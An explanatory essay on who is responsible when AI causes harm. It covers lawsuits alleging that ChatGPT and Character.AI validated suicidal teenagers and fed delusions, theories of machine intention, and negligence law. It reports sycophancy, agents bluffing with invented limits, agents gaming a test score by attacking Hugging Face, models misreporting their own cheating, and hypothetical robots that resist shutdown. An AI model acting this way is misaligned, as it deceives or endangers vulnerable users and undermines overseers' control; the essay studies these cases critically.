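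The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the case. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Some headlines overstated this as a ruling that chatbots are products and not speech. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, reports that Conway also kept the founders in the case and found the allegations about Google's help and knowledge sufficient.

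In January 2026 Character.AI and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and a settlement is not an admission of fault or a finding by a court.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and found it "always validating". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their claim that it became his "confidant and therapist". The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported their allegation that it gave him information about suicide methods. They say OpenAI could have stopped these conversations, since it already blocks requests for copyrighted material. In amending the complaint, they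 added the allegation that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on self-harm and told the model to continue such conversations instead of refusing them.

If the parents can prove their claim, OpenAI did instruct the chatbot to keep talking. It could have done so without wanting the boy to die. The reason could have been humane, because a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, or commercial, because people return to a chatbot that keeps talking.

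OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot of recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI also argued that Adam's own misuse of the platform caused his death.

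Either side could cite the hundred messages. They show that a safeguard was working and that ChatGPT did not simply encourage him. They also suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger and that the conversations continued.

Adam died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it did not contribute to his death. His parents' complaint concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o, the kind that OpenAI later restored and described as more balanced.

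### The San Francisco proceedings and the states

In November 2025, seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that the company released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In an order dated 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court grouped these suits with Raine and four others so that one judge could manage them all (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, and the Raines opposed it. The court paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over.

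The petition behind the order discusses eight of the cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among them, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, but warns that the petition is a partisan document. The plaintiffs blame features such as ChatGPT's human mannerisms, constant availability, sycophancy and memory for personal details. OpenAI's post-mortem on the April update says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company has no evidence that it does so broadly.

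By late July the litigation had grown to about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, according to *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026). These orders concern how to run the litigation and do not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to a death.

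Stein-Erik Soelberg, aged 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges in a state lawsuit that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). His own estate brought a separate federal suit about his suicide. OpenAI argued that the federal case overlapped too much with the state one. In the main federal ruling in April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the suit continue because he doubted the state case would settle every issue (Daily Journal, 2026).

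That same month, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to temporarily keep a man's ChatGPT account blocked after his ex-girlfriend said he would use it to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* notes that OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued. The judge issued the order as a precaution and did not rule on what the chatbot had done.

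On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had done the same in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse OpenAI of making users dependent through sycophancy and by imitating human emotion, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

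This approach may spare the states the hardest part of the families' cases, because a state can show that a company misled the public about a danger without proving what caused any one person's death. But a win on those grounds would also provide less evidence about whether ChatGPT killed anyone.

### Whether anyone asked for the harm

Raine is probably the best-known of these suits, but it is a poor test of the claim that AI harms people only on instruction. If the allegations are true, Adam asked for some of the information that hurt him, and OpenAI's misuse defence relies on that. A child in a crisis is not giving orders in any ordinary sense, and his request does not excuse the chatbot's answer, but a defender of the claim could still say that the chatbot did what its user wanted.

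Several later suits are harder to explain that way. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) concerns Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose. His parents allege that ChatGPT acted as his "drug coach" and failed to warn him of lethal combinations. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a woman whose parents say ChatGPT drew up a plan to reduce the medicine that kept her alive. Mathias Habib, aged 15, died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT led him into these conversations unprompted and convinced him that life was suffering.

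After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families brought seven suits against OpenAI. They claim that the company had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI faces similar claims over a shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

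The table sorts the cases as the plaintiffs describe them.

| Case | Whether anyone wanted the harm | Alleged cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Garcia | The company did not; Sewell had sought a companion | A design that fostered attachment, with weak safeguards for children |
| Raine | OpenAI did not; Adam asked about suicide | Validation learned in training, and loosened safeguards |
| Adams | Her son did, but allegedly because of delusions that ChatGPT had fed; she was the victim, not the user | Sycophancy from training |
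| Nelson | Nobody; he wanted advice about drugs | Missing safeguard |
| Epilepsy death | Nobody; she wanted to take less medicine | Missing safeguard |
| Habib | OpenAI did not; he allegedly had not raised the subject | A design for engagement, with weak safeguards for children |
| Tumbler Ridge | The shooter did | Failure to act on a warning |

Nobody alleges that an OpenAI employee wanted a user to die. The plaintiffs say that the company knew of a danger and went ahead. That resembles the later stage of Facebook's case more than an order to do harm. The Tumbler Ridge case is consistent with the causal reading, because a person meant to kill. The Nelson and epilepsy cases would refute that reading if the parents can prove that the advice contributed to the deaths.

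### Whether the chatbot contributed

That is difficult to prove, partly because so many people use ChatGPT. In their petition to the San Francisco Superior Court, the plaintiffs put its weekly American users at 67.7 million in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 9,500 of those users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on any of them. Many would have talked to it about how they felt. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users, more than a million people worldwide, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

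We therefore cannot tell from the number of tragic transcripts, a few dozen, whether ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide. If it raised the risk by just 1%, about 95 more Americans would die each year. That is more than the number of suits the lawyers expected, yet the change would be hard to see in national statistics. ChatGPT may also talk some people out of suicide, and their families have no reason to sue. Its average effect could be zero even if it contributed to some deaths and prevented others.

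A single case can provide better evidence than the statistics because the conversation with the chatbot is recorded. The coroner in Molly Russell's case could not say how much of the material she saw came from the algorithms, but in the ChatGPT cases a court can read what the person wrote, what ChatGPT replied and in which order. The chatbot is more likely to have contributed if an idea or piece of information first appears in its replies and the person then acts on it, or if it discouraged the person from telling a parent about their plans. It is less likely to have contributed if the person arrived with a settled plan and ChatGPT kept arguing against it.

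A small detail in the Habib case is evidence of this kind. Mathias wrote on the back of a painting that "the flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN". KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports his father saying that "flourishing" and its Greek equivalent, "eudaimonia", came up 32 times in three of his sessions with ChatGPT. The match suggests that the conversations influenced his thinking or that he brought the idea to them, and the full transcripts should show which. Neither finding would prove that the conversations led to his death.

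If Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, it did not start them. But it could still have made them worse, much as the coroner found that online material had harmed Molly, who was already depressed. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a similar claim in a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder, who says that he brought his delusions to ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them. A sycophantic chatbot may well do the most harm to people who are already ill, since their beliefs are the most dangerous for it to agree with.

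Mathias's lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. This is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because many people who die by suicide have no diagnosis, and teenagers can hide distress from everyone around them.

An experiment would give better evidence of what caused these incidents than any transcript. A company can randomly give some users a stronger safeguard and compare how many in each group later show signs of crisis, though it would be unethical to give suicidal people a sycophantic chatbot to see what happens. OpenAI unintentionally ran part of such an experiment before the April release, when it gave a small group of users the sycophantic model and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. If it kept the conversations, it could check whether the small group became more distressed,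 although a group that size might reveal only a large effect.

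## Whether the machine intends the harm, and whether anyone is to blame

Even if nobody at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's users to come to harm, one can still ask whether ChatGPT did. Defenders of the programmed-behaviour view rely on the answer being no. Lewis says that machines have instructions and no intent, and Samuel thought that any intentions a machine seems to show are its programmer's. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether machines can have intentions, partly because they mean different things by the word.

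### What it would mean for a machine to intend something

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that he thought a system has goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them and will act sensibly to reach them. We don't also have to find a feeling of wanting inside it. For example, someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from its circuits or code, but it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and will pick a good move. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance.

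Describing a machine as wanting things can separate its aims from accidents. For example, a feed showed a cyclist a stranger's demand to ban bicycles from main roads. "It wants her to reply" is a good guide to what the feed will show next, and a better one than "It wants to upset her", because the feed would switch to posts about kitchens as soon as those drew more replies.

Others refuse to say that machines have intentions. Johnson and Verdicchio discuss an imagined chess robot that kills a person who tries to unplug it. They call its "drive for self-protection" a metaphor for computation that follows people's instructions, and they fear that such language misleads the public. It can, but critics who stop using the word "intention" still need a way to distinguish what a system steers towards from what it merely happens to cause. Computer scientists have tried to define that difference without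 settling whether machines are conscious.

### A test for intention

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple idea. Someone who acts intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. (This Halpern is a computer scientist at Cornell, not the former IBM programmer.)

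In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill a cousin who stands between him and an inheritance. He knows that a woman named Sibella will be at the table with his cousin. Louis would still plant the bomb if Sibella were safe from it, but not if his cousin were, so he intends only his cousin's death.

The simple test fails if Louis wants both of them dead and either death would be enough reason to plant the bomb. He would still plant it if only one of them would die, so by this test he seems to intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that together account for his choice.

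Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this definition and apply it to AI. Leaving aside cases with several reasons, an agent intends an outcome of its action if:

value of the action ≤ value of some alternative, if the alternative produced the same outcome

The cyclist's feed, which counted a reply as 15 likes, scored her cousin's kitchen photo at 0.25 and the post about the bicycle ban at 0.80. Suppose that she replied to the post about the ban and then lay awake composing better replies. We can test whether the feed intended either result by supposing that both posts would lead to it equally and checking whether the feed would still choose the post about the ban.

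| What is the same for both posts | Kitchen score | Bicycle ban score | Post the feed would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.80 | Bicycle ban |
| A 5% chance that she replies | 0.85 | 0.80 | Kitchen |
| A bad night's sleep | 0.25 | 0.80 | Bicycle ban |

The feed intended to draw a reply, because it would have shown the post about the kitchen if that had been as likely to get one. It would have chosen the post about the bicycle ban even if no bad night had followed, so it did not intend the bad night.

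It is harder to say whether the feed intended her anger. Ward and colleagues also count a necessary step towards a goal as intended. Their imaginary coffee-fetching robot, for example, intends to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has fetched the coffee. If anger makes people reply, then making the cyclist equally angry about the kitchen would raise that post's score too. But whether the feed intended her anger depends on whether its own model of the world links anger to replies, and a system that predicts replies directly from past behaviour may contain no such link.

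Researchers can rarely inspect how a trained model represents the world, and they cannot rely on asking it, since models do not reliably report even their own cheating. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the test that needs only behaviour, in which an observer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the system changes what it does.

They apply this version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain why it went there. Agents that had trained with the coin in many places did change course.

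Even simple devices can pass the behavioural test. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so it would count as intending a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and they think it suits those that behave most like rational agents.

The test can also give a plainly wrong answer. GPT-4 translated a French text about making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so a naive use of the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

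### Intention in law

Some legal claims depend on what a defendant knew or wanted. For instance, an American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a senator, it is hard to say that it knew the record was false.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin write that current AI agents "do not have intentions in the way that humans do". They worry that people who use AI could therefore escape liability under laws that require intent. They propose judging how reasonably people design and use the technology.

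Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reply that courts have never needed to look inside a mind to find an intention. In a Virginia case, a man named Zehmer said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' knowledge to them. Gervais and Nay argue that a court could similarly treat some AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The court would consider how far the system acts on its own initiative, whether it persists towards a goal, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain and how vulnerable its users are.

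Two experiments were meant to show that current agents have the initiative and persistence this approach looks for. In 50 trials, an agent had to set up a web server while the researchers' test environment produced one fault after another. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never substituted a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents bluffed, for example by inventing budget limits that were not in their instructions.

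The server experiment shows only that an agent can persist with a goal people gave it. The negotiations are more relevant to the programmed-behaviour view, because nobody had told the agents to mislead each other. Still, an agent told to minimise cost might reasonably treat bluffing as part of its task.

Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of those who deny on metaphysical grounds that AI can have intentions. But the two pairs are closer than that suggests, because Ayres and Balkin would let courts presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Both pairs also want to hold people and companies responsible for the results. Ayres and Balkin's approach looks easier to apply, since a court would not have to measure an agent's independence or persistence.

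In 2017 the European Parliament suggested making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". Gervais and Nay reject this because nobody can punish, deter or shame an AI system, and because a company could use the system's legal status to shift blame away from itself. They point out that the law already deals with animals, which plainly pursue goals, by making their owners and keepers liable, and a court does not have to decide what the animal intended.

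### Why the causal reading fails either way

The causal reading, that no AI harm occurs without a harmful instruction, fails whether or not machines have intentions. If they have none, and an AI system causes harm that no person wanted, then no person or machine intended the harm, and it didn't require a harmful instruction. If machines do have intentions, training can give a system an aim nobody asked for, as it gave the CoinRun agent the aim of reaching the end of the level, and the system could do harm in pursuing that aim without being instructed to do harm.

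This argument can use one definition of "intention" throughout, though a reader might suspect that the meaning shifts from something like human purpose to something much thinner. Whichever definition one picks, a system either meets it or does not.

The argument needs evidence, because logic alone shows only that such harm is possible. If machines have no intentions, a critic of the causal reading must find a real harm that no person wanted. Molly Russell's death is such a harm, to the extent that the platforms' algorithms contributed to it.

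The evidence for harmful machine aims is weaker. The CoinRun agent hurt nobody. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are a closer example because they were trying to raise a test score, although hacking was the task OpenAI had set them. By Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, they probably intended the attack as a step towards that score, but not the trouble it caused Hugging Face. Nobody has tested this by guaranteeing them the score and checking whether they stopped.

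A defender could reply that a machine's aims are only derived from its designers, but the designers' choices can give it an aim they never had themselves. Gervais and Nay cite the philosopher John Searle, who held that computers have at most derived intentionality, meaning that their states are about something only because people designed them that way. Johnson and Verdicchio likewise trace any robot's goal back to a designer's choice. In the case of the CoinRun agent, the trainers' choices help explain why it aimed for the end of the level, even though they wanted it to collect coins.

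Tort law gives the defender a better reply. Gervais and Nay explain that courts can treat people as intending a harm if they knew with substantial certainty that it would follow, even if they did not want it. By that standard, the farmer who knows the wind will carry her insecticide to the hives intends to kill the bees. A defender could say the same of a company that keeps a product on sale knowing it will injure people. That standard still does not cover harm that nobody foresaw, such as the blocked-up inbox of the clinic whose software had learned to rank broken English low.

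### The responsibility gap

A person can be to blame for harm that they never ordered. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that with learning machines there may be nobody to blame at all:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
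3. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
4. We therefore cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for some of the things it does.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without such machines, so the gap will grow. He imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog, AIBO, which learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. He asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched it on, or nobody.

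Johnson and Verdicchio answer that designers who gave the dog a goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have given it a goal of avoiding obstacles. That seems right for the dog, since anyone can foresee that a galloping robot will bump into things. It is less convincing for harms that people recognise only afterwards, such as the shortcut created by inverted colours in one hospital's X-rays.

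The third step also fits some systems better than others. Matthias was thinking of machines that never stop learning, such as lifts that adjust to the traffic in an office tower. OpenAI released GPT-4o in versions and could test each one before the public used it. Testing did not reveal everything the model would do, but it gave OpenAI more control than the makers of such lifts would have.

### Sparrow's killer robots

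Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. His first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe even our enemies that much respect.

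Sparrow then rules out each candidate for blame. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer gave orders, but these did not determine what the machine chose. The machine cannot be responsible unless we could punish it, and he thinks punishment requires suffering that would move us as human suffering does. He concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

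Sparrow compares the weapons of his time to long-range artillery, where whoever decides to fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He thinks the comparison fails when a weapon really chooses its own targets. Such a weapon would be like a child soldier, independent enough that its commander does not control it but not mature enough to be blamed.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers probably does not help his argument. Most people would blame a commander more for giving a rifle to a ten-year-old than for giving one to an adult. Sparrow could answer that the commander is to blame for sending the child but not for each killing. But sending the child is wrong largely because such killings are likely, so it would be strange not to blame the commander for them too. Even if Sparrow is right about the responsibility gap, it does not excuse an army, because he concludes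 that the army should not have used the weapon.

### Accepting a risk and accepting responsibility

Sparrow's artillery example also suggests a reply to Matthias. A company may not be able to predict what its learning machine will do, but it knows this and can decide whether to release the machine anyway. Matthias half concedes the point in a footnote, saying that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He treats that as separate from responsibility for what a particular lift does. But we blame a drunk driver for hitting a pedestrian even though he could not have predicted whom he would hit or where.

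Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame shows how this can work without any intention to harm. For each thing the person could have done instead, they calculate:

blame = reduction in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost) ÷ N

The person's degree of blame is the highest result. The larger the number N, the less cost counts as an excuse. Suppose a clinic's software has a 60% chance of leaving an urgent message unread for hours, and having a nurse skim the inbox would reduce this to 10%. If the nurse's time costs 20 units and N is 100, the clinic's degree of blame is 0.5 × (100 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4, regardless of what the clinic wanted.

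If the clinic said it thought the risk was tiny, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not always accept its estimate. For example, they judge a doctor who is too lazy to read a drug's warnings by the risk he would have known about if he had read them.

Blame can also seem to disappear because many people share it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. Each can truthfully say that catching less would have made little difference, so each has a low degree of blame. But the group could have saved the fish, so its degree of blame is close to 1, the maximum. Ayres and Balkin note that one company may train a language model, a second may fine-tune it and a third may offer it to the public. An apparent responsibility gap may sometimes arise because nobody has considered the blame of the group as a whole.

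In a related reply to Sparrow, Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for what such weapons do. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing would agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, even without being at fault.

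With the blank cheque, a victim's family would know who has to answer to them, and a general who had signed one would have a good reason to insist on more testing. Sparrow's complaint that punishing the commander is unfair would also be weaker, because this commander volunteered. But signing would not make the general guilty of anything. Someone can owe an explanation, an apology or compensation for an accident without deserving blame for it.

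Some harm will remain that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented. Matthias gives the example of a remote-controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. If the same is true of some accidents with learning machines, paying for the damage through a fund or insurance may be more useful than looking for someone to blame.

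### The wish to punish machines

Eom and colleagues' survey suggested that many people would blame the machine anyway. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) review experiments on this in *Till I can get my satisfaction* and find that people blame AI for harm, though usually less than they blame a human who does the same thing. In one study, participants said, and meant literally, that a robot knew it would cause harm.

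People's wish to punish AI is more confused. Lima and colleagues found that participants wanted to punish AI systems but did not want to give them the money or independence that a punishment could take away. They doubted that punishment would deter an AI or give it what it deserved, and thought its only possible use was to reform the system. In an older experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, a computer cheated people when dividing a sum of money. When they found out, they gave up some of their own share so that the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

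Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap". A court might fine the developer, as the law requires, but leave victims feeling that the real culprit went unpunished. They cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan's point that people cannot simply choose to be satisfied by the punishment of someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. There is still little research on this. People also kick tables they have just walked into, so a wish to punish something does not show that it deserves punishment.

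A company may benefit from this confusion. Ungless and colleagues describe "agency laundering", in which a company uses an algorithm to distance itself from results it is responsible for. They give the example of Air Canada, which tried to distance itself from wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. A tribunal held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website.

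Lewis fears that talk of machines with intentions will encourage such excuses, but Gervais and Nay fear that denying the machine any agency will do so too, because everyone involved can then say that the system acted in a way they never chose. A company can use either argument to avoid blame, so the best protection is to ask what its staff knew and could have done, however they describe the machine. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule".

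## Negligence law and the standard of reasonable care

Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. A person is negligent if they fail to take the care a reasonable person would take, and so harm someone they owed that care. The court considers what the defendant should have known and done, and can award damages without deciding whether the defendant wanted anyone to get hurt.

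### What a claimant must prove

The claimant has to show that four things are more likely than not:

- duty: the defendant had to take care not to harm people in the claimant's position
- breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have
- causation: the carelessness contributed to the harm, and the harm was of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen
- damage: the claimant suffered a loss that courts compensate, such as an injury.

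The man whose message about chest pain sat unread for six hours might win a negligence claim against his clinic. A clinic owes its patients a duty of care, and this one did not check what the software did with urgent messages before it stopped having a nurse skim the inbox. Causation would probably be the hardest part to prove, because he would have to show that a quicker reply would have prevented the permanent damage to his heart. In an English case from the 1960s, a hospital doctor carelessly sent away a night watchman who was vomiting after drinking tea. The tea contained arsenic and the man died, but his widow lost her claim because no treatment could have saved him in time.

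None of the four elements of negligence concerns what the defendant wanted. Ayres and Balkin write that everyone must meet the standard of reasonable care regardless of their actual knowledge and intentions.

### Good intentions are no defence

That rule goes back to *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case. Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to Vaughan's cottages. Damp hay can heat up until it catches fire by itself, and over about five weeks people repeatedly warned Menlove that the stack was dangerous. He said he would "chance it". He did cut a sort of chimney through the hay, but the stack caught fire anyway and the cottages burned down.

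Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement. They said he should not have to pay for lacking the highest order of intelligence. The court disagreed. Chief Justice Tindal thought such a rule would vary as much as the length of people's feet, and he held Menlove to the caution that a man of ordinary prudence would take.

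The objective standard is hard on people who cannot do any better. Companies have less reason to complain, since they can hire someone who understands the danger or wait before releasing a product. OpenAI's expert testers gave a much vaguer warning about the sycophantic GPT-4o update than Menlove's neighbours gave him. But if a user sued, OpenAI could not win just by proving it honestly thought the update was an improvement. The court would consider what a prudent developer would have done after such a warning.

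### The Hand formula

Nobody can guard against everything, so courts need some way to decide how much care is reasonable. The American judge Learned Hand suggested one in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). Omitting the precaution is careless if:

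B < P × L

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so he thought it fair to expect the barge's owner to keep someone on board during daylight working hours.

Suppose an AI company could spend $1 million on a safeguard that removes a 2% chance of a $100 million loss. The expected loss (P × L) is $2 million, twice the cost of the safeguard, so the company would be careless not to install it. This is true even though the loss would fall on other people and the company would pay for the safeguard.

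If the safeguard removes only part of the risk, P should be the reduction in probability. A safeguard that lowers the chance from 2% to 1.2% reduces the average loss by $800,000, so a reasonable company could decide not to spend $1 million on it. The burden also includes what users lose, such as helpful conversations about suicide if a chatbot refuses to discuss it at all.

Developers rarely know the probability of harm, P. Two years later, Hand admitted that of the three quantities, only the burden can ever be estimated in numbers, and often not even that. But a company can often find out what the risk is. Suppose the company thinks P is equally likely to be 4% or zero, and a $50,000 test would show which. If P is 4%, a $1 million safeguard would remove the whole risk.

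| What the company does | Average cost |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | $2 million |
| Installs the safeguard without testing | $1 million |
| Tests, and installs the safeguard only if needed | $550,000 |

Doing nothing is the most expensive choice, so a developer that says "we didn't know" may be admitting carelessness. Someone who sued OpenAI for not testing for sycophancy would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have thought of such a test.

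A company can be negligent for not running such a test even if its competitors did not run one either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had each lost a barge in a gale because they had no working radios to receive the storm warnings. Most tugs at the time did not carry radios, but Hand held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

### What a defendant has to foresee

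A careless defendant does not have to pay for every consequence. In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where workers were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work, made enquiries and decided it was safe to continue. About two days later, molten metal set fire to some cotton waste floating on the oil, and the wharf burned.

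The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, decided in 1961 that they therefore did not have to pay for the fire. Anyone could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf's slipways, but that was a different kind of damage from fire.

The owner of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued and, on different evidence, won. The Privy Council accepted that the engineer of the ship that spilled the oil should have seen a small risk of fire (Hand's P). Stopping the spill would have cost nothing, so Hand's B was zero and the engineer had no good reason to ignore the risk.

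A defendant can be liable for harm without having foreseen how it would come about. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps, during a tea break. Two boys aged eight and ten went in. One of the lamps fell into the hole, its paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have expected an explosion. The House of Lords allowed it because burns were a foreseeable result of children playing with a paraffin lamp, even if the explosion was not.

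Courts sometimes describe the harm more narrowly. In *Doughty v. Turner* (1964), someone at a factory knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. The employer could have foreseen that it would splash and burn somebody. Instead, a minute or two later, a chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the liquid erupt and burn a worker called Doughty. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different danger from a splash and rejected his claim. The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes* and gives defendants some room to argue that the danger they could have foreseen was not the one that caused the harm.

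### "No one could have predicted what the model would do"

An AI company could argue that it is not liable for a harm because it could not have foreseen the details. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will make in answer to a new question, and that a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take to carry out a vague request. If foreseeability required predicting such details, hardly anyone would be liable.

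In most cases *Hughes* is a good answer to this defence. Suppose a hospital relied on a pneumonia detector that had learned to use the inverted colours of one department's X-rays as a shortcut, and the detector missed a patient's pneumonia. Nobody would have needed to foresee the problem with the colours, because missed pneumonia is the kind of harm to expect from a faulty detector. Yao credits a similar reply to the legal scholar Anat Lior, who argues that the failures of AI systems are foreseeable as a class even when particular ones are not.

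The defence is stronger when the kind of harm is new. In 1947 two patients in an English hospital became paralysed after spinal injections. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Nobody knew then that this could happen, so the Court of Appeal held in 1954 that the hospital had not been negligent. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". The first company whose chatbot drew a user into a delusion might fairly have claimed to be surprised, but a company that releases a similar chatbot after the lawsuits of 2025 could not.

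According to Yao, California's statute AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy alone as a defence. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame somebody else.

### Dividing the fault

Yao takes Lior's reply seriously but thinks it shows only that somebody owed a duty of care. The court must still divide the fault, perhaps among the developer who trained a model, the deployer who offers it to the public and the user who gives it a task.

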